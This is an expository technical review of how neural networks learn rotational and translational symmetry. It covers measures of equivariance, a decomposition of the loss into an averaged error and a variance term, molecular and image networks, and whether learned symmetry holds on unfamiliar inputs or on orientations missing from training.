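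CKA is also an imperfect measure of equivariance. It fell to 0.74 for an exactly equivariant representation that included squared features, because the action was no longer orthogonal. It is also barely sensitive to aliasing. When Schlesinger and colleagues downsampled the features of a rotation-equivariant network, the directly measured equivariance error rose from 13% to 22%, or to 15% when they blurred the features first. CKA stayed at about 0.999 in all three cases.

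They then trained ordinary networks on image recognition, colourisation, fluid flow and material stress, with ten runs for each combination of network and dataset. Augmentation made the last layer more equivariant on most tasks but not on colourisation, perhaps because colour depends more on texture than on position.

### The share of the loss

*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (Shen, Nowara and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into two parts to show how much worse the asymmetry makes the predictions, which none of the measures above does.

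Run the network on gx and undo g on the output, which gives Z_g = g⁻¹f(gx). An equivariant network produces the same Z_g for every g. Let μ be the mean of Z_g over the group, which is the prediction from group averaging, and let y be the correct output. If g preserves distances, the squared error on the transformed example, ‖f(gx) − gy‖², equals ‖Z_g − y‖². Writing Z_g − y as (Z_g − μ) + (μ − y) and averaging over the group gives

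E‖Z_g − y‖² = ‖μ − y‖² + E‖Z_g − μ‖² + 2(μ − y)·E(Z_g − μ).

The last term is zero because μ is the mean of Z_g. The loss is therefore the error of the group-averaged prediction plus the variance around it. The formula given earlier for augmentation in an invariant task is a special case.

Suppose the un-rotated predictions for an image in its four orientations are 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, and the target is 1.5. The mean is 1.0, so the first part is (1.0 − 1.5)² = 0.25. The variance is (0 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0)/4 = 0.02. The total is 0.27, which matches the average of the four separate squared errors (0.25, 0.09, 0.49 and 0.25). Asymmetry accounts for 0.02/0.27, or about 7%, of the loss.

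Group averaging would remove exactly this 7%. An equivariant architecture would also have no variance, but its average prediction could be better or worse, so we can't predict the effect of changing the architecture from this share.

The share also depends on accuracy. If the target were 1.1, the same four predictions would give a loss of 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, and asymmetry would account for two thirds of it. The share can therefore be small either because the network is nearly symmetric or because its predictions are poor.

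For other convex losses, such as cross-entropy, the two parts don't have such a simple form. But by Jensen's inequality, the loss of the averaged prediction is no larger than the average loss, so Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to asymmetry.

With continuous rotations, we can only sample the group, and the variance across N samples is on average (N − 1)/N of the true variance. If the four predictions above came from random rotations, the corrected variance would be 0.02 × 4/3 = 0.027, or about 10% of the loss. Shen and colleagues applied this correction and found that five to ten rotations per molecule were enough for a stable estimate.

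### Three molecular networks

Shen and colleagues tracked this share on held-out data while training three networks whose architectures don't guarantee rotation symmetry:

| Network | Task | Parameters | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EScAIP | Predict the forces on a molecule's atoms | 6 million | 950,000 |
| Proteína | Generate protein backbones from noise | 60 million | 225,000 |
| VoxMol | Remove noise from molecules on a 3D grid | 111 million | 1.1 million |

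In all three networks, the share fell steeply within the first 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. For VoxMol it dropped from 80% to about 2%, and for EScAIP it reached 0.1%. Smaller and larger versions of the networks behaved similarly. The timing depended on the number of steps, not on how often the network had seen each example. With the full dataset, Proteína's share reached its low point 4% of the way through the first pass. With only 200 proteins, it took about the same number of steps, or 53 passes.

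After the initial fall, the share often rose again. VoxMol's share was between 5% and 10% after 50,000 steps. It rose because the network's variance levelled off or fell slowly while the error of its averaged prediction kept shrinking, as in the example with the closer target, and not because the network became less symmetric. EScAIP's share rose from 0.1% to 0.3% for the same reason, but by the end of training it was only 0.006%.

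The share of Proteína's loss due to asymmetry depended on how much noise remained in the protein. The network learns to predict the velocities that move atoms from random positions at t = 0 to a finished structure at t = 1. After a million training steps, asymmetry accounted for 0.04% of the loss at t = 0, about 6% at t = 0.90 and 3% at t = 0.99. An earlier study of the same network measured the variance without comparing it to the loss, and found the greatest asymmetry at t = 0.5. Shen and colleagues' figures come from only 24 proteins, so small differences between times may not be reliable.

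EScAIP's very low share says little about augmentation, because its training used none. Most of its symmetry comes from its architecture. Its hidden features h don't change under rotation, and only the last layer can break the symmetry. For each atom, that layer computes the force along the x-axis as

Σ eₓ (wₓ·h),

where the sum runs over neighbouring atoms, eₓ is the x-component of the vector between the two atoms, and wₓ is a list of learned weights. The y- and z-axes have their own lists. If the hidden features are varied enough, the network is equivariant exactly when the three lists are equal. Shen and colleagues prove that the asymmetric part of the loss is proportional, within fixed limits, to the squared distance of the three lists from their mean.

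EScAIP also provides the clearest failure. With only 500 or 5,000 training molecules, the share still fell early on, but the equivariance error on held-out molecules then grew until the end of training. With larger datasets, it shrank in the long run. Shen and colleagues suggest that this growth is a type of overfitting. When there are few molecules, each in a fixed orientation, weighting the three axes differently may help the network fit the training forces. Even in these runs, most of the loss came from the averaged prediction.

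### Why symmetry can come early

Shen and colleagues argue that the networks learned symmetry first because it is easier than the prediction task. As evidence, they measured the curvature of both parts of the loss after 500 training steps. When the condition number (the largest curvature divided by the smallest positive one) is large, gradient descent must take small steps to stay stable in the steepest direction, so it progresses slowly in the flattest.

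For EScAIP, the condition number was about 1 billion for the error of the averaged prediction and 1 million for the asymmetry. It was also lower for the asymmetry in the other networks, by a factor of about 100 for Proteína and 10 for VoxMol. This supports the explanation, but the measurements covered only 1,500 to 33,000 weights in the last layers of each network. The size of the gap between the two condition numbers also doesn't predict the speed very well, since VoxMol's share fell about as early as EScAIP's.

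Other symmetries can be much harder to learn. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) studied the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), which predicts the properties of molecules and materials and learns rotation symmetry from augmentation. In one test, the target stayed the same under rotation but changed sign under reflection. Neither the prediction error nor the equivariance error improved for about 120 passes through the training data, and then both fell steeply. PET could represent the target only by combining at least three vectors, and at first it had almost no features of this kind.

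In another test, the target was a tensor feature of order ℓ = 8. PET did not learn it in 2,000 passes and instead predicted values near zero. Its equivariance error still fell, because an output of zero is symmetric. When Domina and colleagues gave the network spherical harmonics up to order 4 or 8 as inputs, it learned the target.

### How small is the remaining asymmetry?

On more ordinary tasks, PET became fairly symmetric. Domina and colleagues measured the standard deviation of Z_g over all rotations and reflections and compared it with the prediction error on test structures. The median ratio was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress, when the model predicted forces and stress directly. Shen and colleagues' share of the loss is based on squared quantities, so the comparable figures are the squares of these ratios, very roughly 1%, 10% and 7%.

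Domina and colleagues also refitted PET's last linear layer with a symmetry penalty. This halved the equivariance error for part of the stress prediction and raised the prediction error by less than 1%. The other outputs improved only modestly, which suggests that augmentation had already removed most of the asymmetry that refitting the last layer could remove.

Some networks look much less symmetric under a stricter test. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) scored 64 pretrained networks that predict energies and forces. The score is exp(−d/λ), where d is the deviation from exact symmetry and λ is 0.001 for the symmetry tests. Most networks with built-in rotation symmetry scored above 0.98, while PET, ORB and AllScaip, three families without it, scored close to zero. But a deviation of 0.01 already gives a score of e⁻¹⁰,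 or about 0.00005, so a network can score near zero even if its asymmetry accounts for only a small share of the loss.

The same tests show that a network can satisfy one symmetry but not a closely related one. DPA-4-Pro scored 0.994 for rotations but 0.035 for mirror symmetry, which its architecture doesn't enforce.

Small networks also remain far from exact symmetry. In *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026), fully connected networks trained with augmentation had equivariance errors of about 0.04 to 0.12, roughly 10,000 times those of equivariant networks. Augmentation often made only a modest difference. For example, it reduced the error in one output from 0.051 to 0.039 for a group of 64 rotations.

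Training on more data appears to make networks more symmetric. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) reports that increasing the training set from 1 million to 4 million molecules made a network's hidden features more equivariant and its energies and forces more accurate. More data could improve both, so this doesn't show that the added symmetry caused the added accuracy. The correlation among the 410 image classifiers doesn't establish causation either.

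Whether the remaining asymmetry matters depends on the use. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) examined crystal structures relaxed to their lowest energy by networks without built-in rotation symmetry. The asymmetry slightly distorted the crystals, but their overall vibrational spectrum was practically indistinguishable from that of the undistorted structure.

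## Does a learned symmetry hold on new kinds of input?

Suppose a network trained on handwritten digits in all four orientations is then given a picture of a shirt. It has only seen quarter-turns of digits. An exactly invariant architecture would still give the same output for every orientation of the shirt, but a learned invariance need not carry over, as the four-pixel and linear examples showed.

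The direct experiments on real networks date from 2018 to 2023, and several used networks that are very small by today's standards. Their results differ on how much of the symmetry holds on new kinds of input, partly because the experiments measured it in different ways.

### From digits to clothing

Moskalev and colleagues compared weight tying, augmentation and a penalty on the same small network, which had five fully connected layers with 128 units in each hidden layer, or about 230,000 weights. They trained it on 10,000 images of digits and tested it on 50,000. The weight-tied version tied weights only in its first layer, followed by pooling over the group. The penalised version minimised the squared difference between the raw scores for an image and its transformed copy. All three versions trained on augmented data, so the penalty was used on top of augmentation.

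They ran the comparison once with quarter-turns and once with a group of three sideways shifts that wrap around the image:

| Symmetry | Method | Accuracy | Score error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-turns | Weight tying | 94.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Quarter-turns | Augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Quarter-turns | Penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Shifts | Weight tying | 96.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
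| Shifts | Augmentation | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Shifts | Penalty | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The score error is half the squared distance between the two sets of raw scores, so the typical distance for quarter-turns was about 14 with augmentation and 0.2 with the penalty. The last column compares saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's decision. Moskalev and colleagues turned the two maps to the same orientation and took the cosine of the angle between them, so a value of 1 means the network relied on the same parts of the digit both times.

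The augmented network was almost as accurate as the weight-tied one, but it relied on different parts of a digit in each orientation. In its last hidden layer, the four versions of one digit could be far apart and still fall inside the region for the correct class. The network had learned something closer to four digit classifiers, one per orientation, than to a single classifier unaffected by orientation. There is therefore no particular reason to expect it to classify a shirt the same way in all four orientations, even if it does so for digits.

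To test this, Moskalev and colleagues blended the digit data with images of clothing, raising the share of clothing from 0 to 1. At each step they measured the KL divergence between the class probabilities before and after the transformation. With augmentation alone, the divergence rose quickly even when the share of clothing was small, but with the penalty it stayed low even when the share was large. The weight-tied network was invariant throughout, as its architecture guarantees.

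Accuracy followed a different pattern. The weight-tied network kept more of its accuracy under drift than the augmented one. The penalised network did too for shifts, but not for quarter-turns, even though its predictions still agreed across orientations. Moskalev and colleagues suggest that networks that are more accurate on familiar data tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar data too, and the penalty had lowered accuracy more for quarter-turns (6 points) than for shifts (3 points). These comparisons are meaningful only while the digit is still legible, because none of a digit classifier's labels is correct for a shirt.

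### Invariance or insensitivity?

A network can give the same output for every orientation either because it ignores orientation specifically or because it responds weakly to any change in the input. Moskalev and colleagues measured general sensitivity as the largest ratio of the change in the scores to a small change in the input. This sensitivity was considerably smaller in the penalised networks than in the augmented ones, for both groups and for three forms of the penalty: the KL divergence, the squared difference of the scores, and the squared difference divided by the squared size of the scores. All three forms also lowered accuracy.

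Low sensitivity could account for some of the good results under drift, because the KL divergence depends on the size of the scores. Suppose a network with two classes scores the first class 5 points higher than the second when a shirt is upright, and 5 points lower when the shirt lies on its side. The KL divergence between the two outputs is 4.9. If we divide all the scores by ten, the divergence falls to 0.12, although the predicted label still changes.

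Dividing the penalty by the size of the scores stops a network from lowering the penalty by shrinking all its scores. But the network can still add the same large constant to every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged and makes the relative difference tiny. Nearly constant features also explain why an untrained network ranked first on the relative Lie derivative measure in the comparison by Schlesinger and colleagues.

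Insensitivity can't be the whole explanation on digits. The penalised network still classified 87.9% of them correctly, so it must have responded to the differences between them. Saliency similarity also ignores the overall strength of the response, and it was far higher than with augmentation. (Moskalev and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty to reach a similarity of at least 0.95, so that value was a target and not a finding.)

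There is more reason for doubt on clothing. Most digits in this dataset fit roughly within the middle 20 by 20 pixels of a 28 by 28 image, while clothing often fills the frame. As with the blank corners discussed earlier, training doesn't make the first-layer weights symmetric at pixels that are always blank. This may be why the augmented network's invariance broke down so quickly. The penalised network's first layer has the same problem, so if its output hardly changes when an image of a shirt is rotated, a likely reason is that its later layers dampen differences of every kind.

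A fairer test would compare how much the output changes when a shirt turns with how much it changes when a shoe replaces the shirt. The first change should be much smaller than the second if the network ignores orientation, but both would be small if the network responds weakly to any change in its input. The drift experiment didn't include this comparison.

Moskalev and colleagues' proof about linear networks, described earlier, shows only that training on the penalty for a single transformation can't increase the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W stretches an input. The norm may stay the same. For example, suppose W multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1. If ε points along the second coordinate, training reduces the 1 to 0 and the spectral norm remains 3. If ε points along the first coordinate instead, the norm falls from 3 to 1.

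Training on many images removes sensitivity in more directions, but in a linear network these are only the directions that any invariant linear network must ignore, including a weight-tied one. An invariant nonlinear network doesn't have to ignore them. It can respond strongly to a smudge on an upright digit, as long as it responds equally to the turned smudge on the turned digit. The proof therefore doesn't explain the loss of sensitivity in the experiment, which is an empirical result. The sensitivity test also used the augmented networks as its baseline, so it doesn't show how sensitive an exactly invariant network would have been.

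### Absolute and relative measures

Lyle and colleagues ran a simpler version of the experiment in 2020. They trained fully connected networks on images of digits or clothing, with quarter-turn augmentation, and tracked the variance of the outputs over the four orientations. The variance was low on test images from the training dataset, but when the network trained on digits, its variance on clothing rose as its variance on digits fell. The results on the unfamiliar dataset also differed much more from one random starting point to another. This would be expected if training does not determine the network's behaviour on unfamiliar data, just as it did not determine the coefficient t in the four-pixel example.

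An untrained network often gives nearly the same output for every image, so its variance starts low. Training makes it respond more strongly to images in general, and on digits it also makes the responses agree across orientations. Some of the rise in variance on clothing may only reflect the stronger response, so the rise doesn't show that the network was unlearning a symmetry.

*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) included untrained networks as a control. The team trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten steerable ones on digits at random angles, and both kinds reached more than 98% accuracy. They measured invariance to 45-degree turns on increasingly unfamiliar images, including digits with noise, blur or inverted brightness, characters from other alphabets, and greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10.

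Kvinge and colleagues mainly measured invariance using the features that enter the last layer. They computed the distance between the features of each rotated copy and the average over all eight copies, then divided it by the typical distance between the features of different images. By this measure, the augmented networks were much more invariant than untrained ones on the unfamiliar images, and only slightly less invariant than the steerable networks. They concluded that learned invariance carries over to unfamiliar data, but only mildly. They warn that on very different images, apparent invariance could come from insensitivity.

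When they measured the KL divergence of the class probabilities instead, the ranking changed. The untrained networks now appeared the most invariant, followed by the steerable networks and then the augmented ones. A hypothetical example shows how both rankings can be right:

| | Change when an image turns | Difference between two images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 2 | 20 | 0.10 |
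| Untrained network | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.63 |

The untrained network has the smaller change, but rotating an image affects it almost as much as replacing the image with a different one. The ratio of these two effects better indicates whether the network has learned to ignore rotation in particular.

Ratios can mislead too, because they also fall when the features of different images move further apart. When Kvinge and colleagues replaced distance with cosine similarity, the ratio made ordinary networks appear more invariant than steerable ones, both on familiar digits and on unfamiliar images. Without the ratio, the steerable networks were more invariant on digits, and the two kinds were often comparable on the unfamiliar images. The ordinary networks had mainly learned to separate different images, and had not pulled rotated copies of one image closer together than the steerable networks had.

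The choice of measure accounts for much of the disagreement between these studies. Lyle and colleagues used variance and Moskalev and colleagues used KL divergence, which are both absolute measures, whereas the milder finding comes from a ratio. The networks also differed. In a fully connected network, each pixel has its own weights, so the weights for pixels at the edges of the image may learn nothing useful from digits. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, and a filter that has learned to respond to pen strokes can also respond to the outline of a sleeve. Some of the shifts were also much smaller, such as adding noise to digits.

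Kvinge and colleagues also looked at where in the network the invariance arose. The hidden layers of the ordinary networks did not become more equivariant during training, at least if we assume each feature map should rotate with the image. They also searched the filters of AlexNet, an older image classifier, for rotated copies of one another, which a group convolution would contain. Augmentation didn't appear to produce any. The invariance of the ordinary networks seemed to come from their final layers, which are also the most closely adapted to the training classes. That could be one reason the invariance only partly carries over to new kinds of input.

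### Unusual photographs

With larger networks and ordinary photographs, the unfamiliar inputs can be much closer to the training data. Azulay and Weiss studied single-pixel shifts in networks trained on ImageNet. Training had covered these shifts by cropping each photograph at a random position and size. Striding explains part of the networks' instability, as described earlier, but a network could in principle have learned to compensate for it. Azulay and Weiss asked why augmentation didn't teach this.

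Their answer was that a network can fit its training data by becoming stable only on images like those in the training set. ImageNet covers a narrow range of compositions. Almost all its photographs of Tibetan terriers, for instance, are close-ups with the dog's face in the centre, so the networks were trained on few pictures of a small terrier in the corner.

To test this explanation, Azulay and Weiss gave each test photograph a typicality score, its average similarity to the ten most similar training images, measured using features from a late layer of one of the networks. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical ones in nearly 30% of cases. All of these photographs had been cropped in the same way as in training, so an unusual size or a black border can't explain the difference. Networks with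 built-in blurring showed the same pattern, with changes in up to 20% of cases.

Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the top label changed, because a network might give two labels nearly equal probability on an unusual photograph, so that any small change could switch the top label. The change in probability also grew as images became less typical. Networks were more stable on images about which another network was confident, but confidence appeared to predict stability less well than similarity to the training images did.

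A second test varied the size of the photograph within a larger frame. When the photograph was about 220 pixels, close to the networks' expected input size, a one-pixel change altered the label roughly 10% of the time. At 100 pixels, the rate was about 30%, the figure given earlier.

Azulay and Weiss trained three ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10: one without augmentation, one on images shrunk and placed at random on a black background, and one on images enlarged and cropped at random. Each kind of augmentation made predictions more stable under one-pixel shifts, but mainly for test images prepared in the same way. Changing the size and surroundings of an object was therefore enough to weaken the learned stability, even though the classes and the shift stayed the same.

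These results fit better with the rapid breakdown in Moskalev and colleagues' experiment than with a learned symmetry partly carrying over to new kinds of input. But counting changed labels is a strict measure, because it treats a narrow flip between two dog breeds the same as a flip between a dog and a teapot. It also ignores changes in the network's output that leave the label the same.

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* measured the equivariance error of pretrained classifiers on ImageNet's training and test images and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs similar to CIFAR-10. It also used two medical datasets, one of microscope images of tissue and one of retina photographs. The error rose from training images to test images, and rose again on the unfamiliar medical images. This has some practical importance because developers often start from ImageNet networks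 when they build medical image classifiers.

The gap was about the same for convolutional networks and vision transformers. Weight sharing did not visibly reduce it, presumably because both kinds of network have similar sources of aliasing.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The measure depends on the scale of the network's outputs, which may differ between a tissue slide and an image of a dog. It also depends on how much the images themselves change. Kvinge and colleagues point out that finely detailed images change more under rotation than smooth ones, and that a blank image doesn't change at all. Shifts also change detailed images more. If a striped pattern has twice as many stripes, its pixels change twice as fast as it moves. A network with the same sensitivity to pixel changes would then have four times the squared error, without having become any worse at ignoring shifts.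 The comparison between architectures is more reliable, because both kinds of network received the same images.

A loss of symmetry can also help identify inputs from outside the training distribution, as in work by Kaur and colleagues that Kvinge and colleagues cite. The check needs no labels, so a user can run it while the network is in use. An exactly symmetric network can't provide this signal, because its symmetry holds on every input.

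### Larger and newer networks

These findings remain a standard reference. In October 2026, Schlesinger and colleagues argued for better measures, citing Moskalev and colleagues and the Lie derivative paper for the claim that learned symmetry can fail further from the training data, but their own tests of augmentation used held-out data from the same sources as the training data. Other work from 2026 examines larger or more modern networks but bears on the question less directly than the older experiments.

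A network trained with random rotations can remain noticeably asymmetric even on the kind of images it was trained on. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) tested VMamba, a recent type of network that reads an image as a sequence of patches. It was trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with random rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction. The equivariance error was still 0.179, and accuracy varied between 85.0% and 86.5% over the four quarter-turns. Rotation augmentation also lowered accuracy on upright images from 87.96% to 86.50%. An equivariant version of the network scored between 88.44% and 88.58% across orientations and levels of augmentation.

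Hänseroth and Dreßler come closer to testing new inputs in their study of 64 pretrained networks for atomic energies and forces. They generated one set of small test structures for all the networks, using ten elements from lithium to sulphur, and did not tailor it to any network's training data. The near-zero scores of PET, ORB and AllScaip, discussed earlier, show that these networks deviated from exact symmetry by more than about 0.005 for every element, but they don't show how much more.

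Other networks scored between these and the exactly equivariant ones. The UMA networks, for example, scored between 0.65 and 0.91, which corresponds to deviations of roughly 0.0001 to 0.0004. So a network without exact symmetry doesn't necessarily score poorly.

Without a comparison with familiar structures, we can't tell whether PET's symmetry weakened on the test structures or was equally imperfect on its training data. The earlier figures for PET from Domina and colleagues can't provide this comparison because they are relative to the prediction error and so are on a different scale. Hänseroth and Dreßler recommend adding rotated copies to the training data of such networks and using the score to check whether this helps. Running that check on both the training structures and the new ones would show how much of any improvement carries over.

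*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) examines a question similar to the one in the digit and clothing experiments, but for vision-language models, which process both images and text. It gives the models an image and a second version that is rotated, rescaled or unchanged. The models have to recognise that both show the same content and identify the transformation. The images range from sparse sketches to photographs and abstract art. Because these models learn mostly from natural images, the paper's hypothesis is that their performance depends on how familiar the content is rather than on a consistent grasp of geometry.

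This design tests recognition through a model's answers, which is a looser requirement than equal outputs. It is also less controlled than the small experiments. Moskalev and colleagues knew that their networks had trained on every quarter-turn, so a failure on clothing had to come from the clothing. If a vision-language model fails on a rotated sketch, the cause could be the sketch, the rotation, or too few sketches in that orientation in its training data.

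## Does a learned symmetry extend to transformations missing from training?

If a network's architecture guarantees rotation symmetry, an angle missing from training doesn't affect its accuracy, provided that the task and the loss have the same symmetry. To prove this, let y be the correct output for x. The task has the symmetry if gy is the correct output for gx, and the loss has it if applying g to both the prediction and the correct output leaves the loss unchanged. Then

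ℓ(f(gx), gy) = ℓ(g f(x), gy) = ℓ(f(x), y).

The first step uses the network's equivariance, and the second uses the symmetry of the loss. The error is therefore the same at every point of an orbit, even if training covered only one of those points.

Both conditions matter. Digit recognition fails the first for half-turns, because a half-turn changes a 6 into a 9. Squared error meets the second when g is a rotation, but not when g doubles every length, because the squared error at gx is then four times as large as at x.

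The proof shows that the network's error on an image is exactly the same in every orientation, but it doesn't show that the error is low.

### Training on a wedge of orientations

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, tested whether a learned symmetry extends to orientations missing from training, using models that predict how a scene will change after an action. The study has a single author and used small networks, all trained on a laptop. In each model, an encoder turns the scene into a list of numbers, called a latent, and a predictor computes the next latent from the current one and the action. The training scenes covered only a 90-degree wedge of orientations. Wang then rotated the test scenes into other orientations and divided each model's squared error by the squared error of always predicting no change,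 so a value above 1 means the model did worse than predicting no change.

The proof also holds for this relative error. Rotating a scene rotates the latents without changing their lengths, so the squared error and its divisor stay the same.

| Test | Model | Error, familiar orientations | Worst error, new orientations | Median ratio, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, pushing a block | Equivariant | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
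| 2D, pushing a block | Unconstrained | 1.14 | 15.70 | 12.7 |
| 3D point clouds | Equivariant | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| 3D point clouds | Unconstrained | 0.31 | 5.28 | 17.2 |

The errors come from single runs, so dividing them doesn't give exactly the median ratios. As Wang points out, the ratio of 1.00 only confirms that the code is right, because the ratio is proven to be 1.00. The informative result is how badly the unconstrained model did. That result is less convincing in 2D than in 3D, because the unconstrained 2D model was already less accurate than a prediction of no change, even on the orientations it had trained on.

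A test on recordings of a real robot arm doesn't have this problem. In familiar orientations, the equivariant and unconstrained models had almost the same error (0.003 and 0.004). Averaged over random rotations, the unconstrained model's error was 11.4 times as large, while the equivariant model's error didn't change.

The unconstrained models failed on some predictions but not others. When Wang trained a model on the positions and directions in the block-pushing task instead of latents, its error in new orientations rose only to 0.089 for the position of the pushing agent, but from 0.77 to 2.33 for the direction of the block. The agent's motion is nearly linear in the inputs, and a linear function that is correct on a 90-degree wedge is correct everywhere, because the vectors in the wedge span the whole plane. The block's rotation isn't linear, so its behaviour in the wedge doesn't determine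 its behaviour elsewhere.

In another 3D experiment, with 512 training examples, the equivariant model's error was 0.43 in every orientation. This was worse than the unconstrained model's 0.22 in familiar orientations but much better than its 3.15 in the rest. The unconstrained model had seven times as many parameters. When it was trained on more data from the same wedge for a fixed number of passes, its error over all rotations fell from 2.25 with 512 examples to 0.64 with 2,048, then rose to 0.96 with 8,192.

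### Augmenting over part of a group

Data augmentation can supply the missing rotations if the designer knows what they are. Wang varied how much of the rotation group the augmentation covered, using simpler models and a simulated world with exact rotation symmetry. These are the ratios of the error in new orientations to the error in the original wedge:

| Rotations used in training | 2D ratio | 3D ratio |
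|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 67 | 951 |
| Up to 90° | 119 | 38 |
| Up to 135° | not tested | 2.1 |
| Up to 180° | 23 | 1.46 (whole group) |
| Up to 270° | 2.9 | not tested |
| Up to 360° | 1.06 (whole group) | not applicable |

In three dimensions, a rotation of up to 180 degrees about a freely chosen axis can produce any orientation. The equivariant model again had a ratio of 1.00. The unaugmented ratios are much larger than the 13 and 17 in the earlier tests because the models and tasks differ, so the benefit of augmentation is best judged by comparing ratios within this table.

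Full augmentation nearly removed the gap in accuracy, while partial augmentation narrowed it much less. Some of the improvement with wider coverage is automatic, because fewer test orientations are missing from training.

A second experiment avoids this problem by testing only on orientations outside the augmented range. Wang augmented the training data with rotations covering half the circle in 2D, or rotations of up to 90 degrees in 3D, and varied network and dataset size. The largest networks had about 300 times as many parameters as the equivariant model, and the largest dataset was 16 times the size of the smallest. The ratio stayed between 21 and 49 in 2D and between 41 and 106 in 3D.

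The 2D ratio of error in new orientations to error in familiar ones rose from 30 with the smallest network and dataset to 49 with the largest. Wang explains that error fell faster in familiar orientations, which raises the ratio even if both errors fall, so the increase doesn't mean the larger network was worse in new orientations. The networks were plain fully connected ones trained from scratch, so the experiment provides little evidence about large pretrained networks.

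Even with full augmentation, the relative equivariance error was 0.078 in 2D and 0.051 in 3D, compared with less than a millionth for the equivariant model. Small errors of this kind can build up when a model's output becomes its next input. In another of Wang's tests, an unconstrained model's equivariance error grew from 0.023 after one step to 0.37 after 16, while the equivariant model's stayed at the level of rounding error.

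The practical difference was small for planning, though. A planner used the models to choose actions that would turn an object to a target orientation. The unaugmented model's final error was 40% larger in new orientations than in familiar ones. Full augmentation reduced the increase to 7% (confidence interval about 1% to 12%), and the equivariant model showed no difference between new and familiar orientations.

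Wang also reports that augmentation did not make this model's latents more equivariant. That result is hard to interpret because the measure assumes that the latents rotate in a prescribed way, and Schlesinger and colleagues showed that such an assumption can mislead.

### Why small rotations don't add up

Any rotation is a series of small ones, so it might seem that a network that has learned to ignore small rotations should ignore large ones too. Let r be a turn of 30 degrees, and suppose that training has taught an invariant network that f(rx) = f(x) for every upright image x. To extend this to 60 degrees, we need

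f(r(rx)) = f(rx) = f(x).

The network has learned the second equality. The first applies the same rule to rx, an image already tilted by 30 degrees. With a hard constraint, the rule holds for every input, including rx, so the chain can continue through a full rotation. With augmentation up to 30 degrees, training never compares rx with r(rx), because r(rx) lies outside the training range.

For a learned symmetry, a new transformation therefore simply produces another unfamiliar input. The network has learned to give matching outputs on a particular set of images, which doesn't include the image at 60 degrees. It hasn't learned a rule about rotation that it could apply twice to handle that image.

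Training on one transformation can sometimes help with another. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) found that augmentations unrelated to the symmetries of the data still improved a classifier's accuracy on rotated CIFAR-10 photographs. They give two general reasons why augmentation helps. It widens the range of training images, and it adds randomness that steers training towards flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. Neither reason involves rotation, so the classifier may simply have become better at recognising objects in general, including in rotated images. Because the test measured accuracy, it doesn't show whether the outputs for different orientations became more similar.

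### Soft constraints on part of a group

Few studies test symmetry penalties that cover only part of a group. Most studies, including the one by Moskalev and colleagues, penalise asymmetry under the same transformations they later test.

Wang provides one exception. The test paired an equivariant encoder, whose weights were fixed, with an unconstrained predictor trained on a wedge of orientations. A training penalty measured how far the predictor departed from equivariance when the latents were rotated. When the penalty covered rotations about all three axes, the ratio of error in new orientations to error in familiar ones fell from 2.25 to 1.09. Part of this drop came from a worse fit in familiar orientations, where the reported figures imply that error rose from 0.45 to about 0.58. In new orientations, error fell from about 1.0 to 0.63, compared with 0.30 for an equivariant predictor.

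Wang then penalised only rotations about the vertical axis. Performance improved by 46% on new rotations about that axis but by only 17% on rotations about other axes. Wang concludes that the penalty transferred only the symmetry it covered. The 17% improvement suggests that some of the benefit extended to other axes, though most was confined to the penalised one. This is a single small experiment, and the predictor had the advantage of an encoder that was already exactly equivariant.

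Another of Wang's experiments varied the strictness of a soft constraint. The network's output was the sum of an equivariant part and a free part, and a term in the loss penalised the size of the free part's output. Training again covered only some orientations. The ranges below are for four versions of a 2D task, one with exact symmetry and three in which the symmetry was increasingly broken:

| Network | Ratio of new to familiar error |
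|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant | 1.00 |
| Penalty weight 1 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 4.6 to 22 |
| Penalty weight 0.0001 | 9.3 to 43 |
| No equivariant part | 34 to 45 |

A strong penalty kept most of the architecture's benefit, and a weak one lost most of it. One would expect this if the penalty measures the free part only on training orientations, because the free part can be small on those orientations and large on others. Similarly, the coefficient t in the four-pixel example had no effect until the diagonals differed.

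*Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (Li and Cheng, 2026) uses a different kind of soft constraint. The network receives each input together with copies transformed by a few chosen rotations. It processes all of these views with the same weights, passes information between them, and combines them into one output. Nothing forces the output to be symmetric, and the loss has no symmetry penalty.

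A test on three-dimensional shapes used training views rotated about the x and y axes but not the z axis. Replacing half-turn views with quarter-turn views raised accuracy by 8.97 percentage points on shapes rotated about z and changed it by only 0.33 points on unrotated shapes. Adding a training view rotated about z gave only 0.51 points more.

The way rotations combine may explain why the z view added so little. A quarter-turn about x, followed by one about y and the reverse of the first, is a quarter-turn about z. An exactly equivariant network with quarter-turn symmetry about x and y would therefore also have it about z. Half-turn symmetry about x and y would give it only half-turn symmetry about z. Li and Cheng's network is not exactly equivariant, so this is only a possible reason for its improvement.

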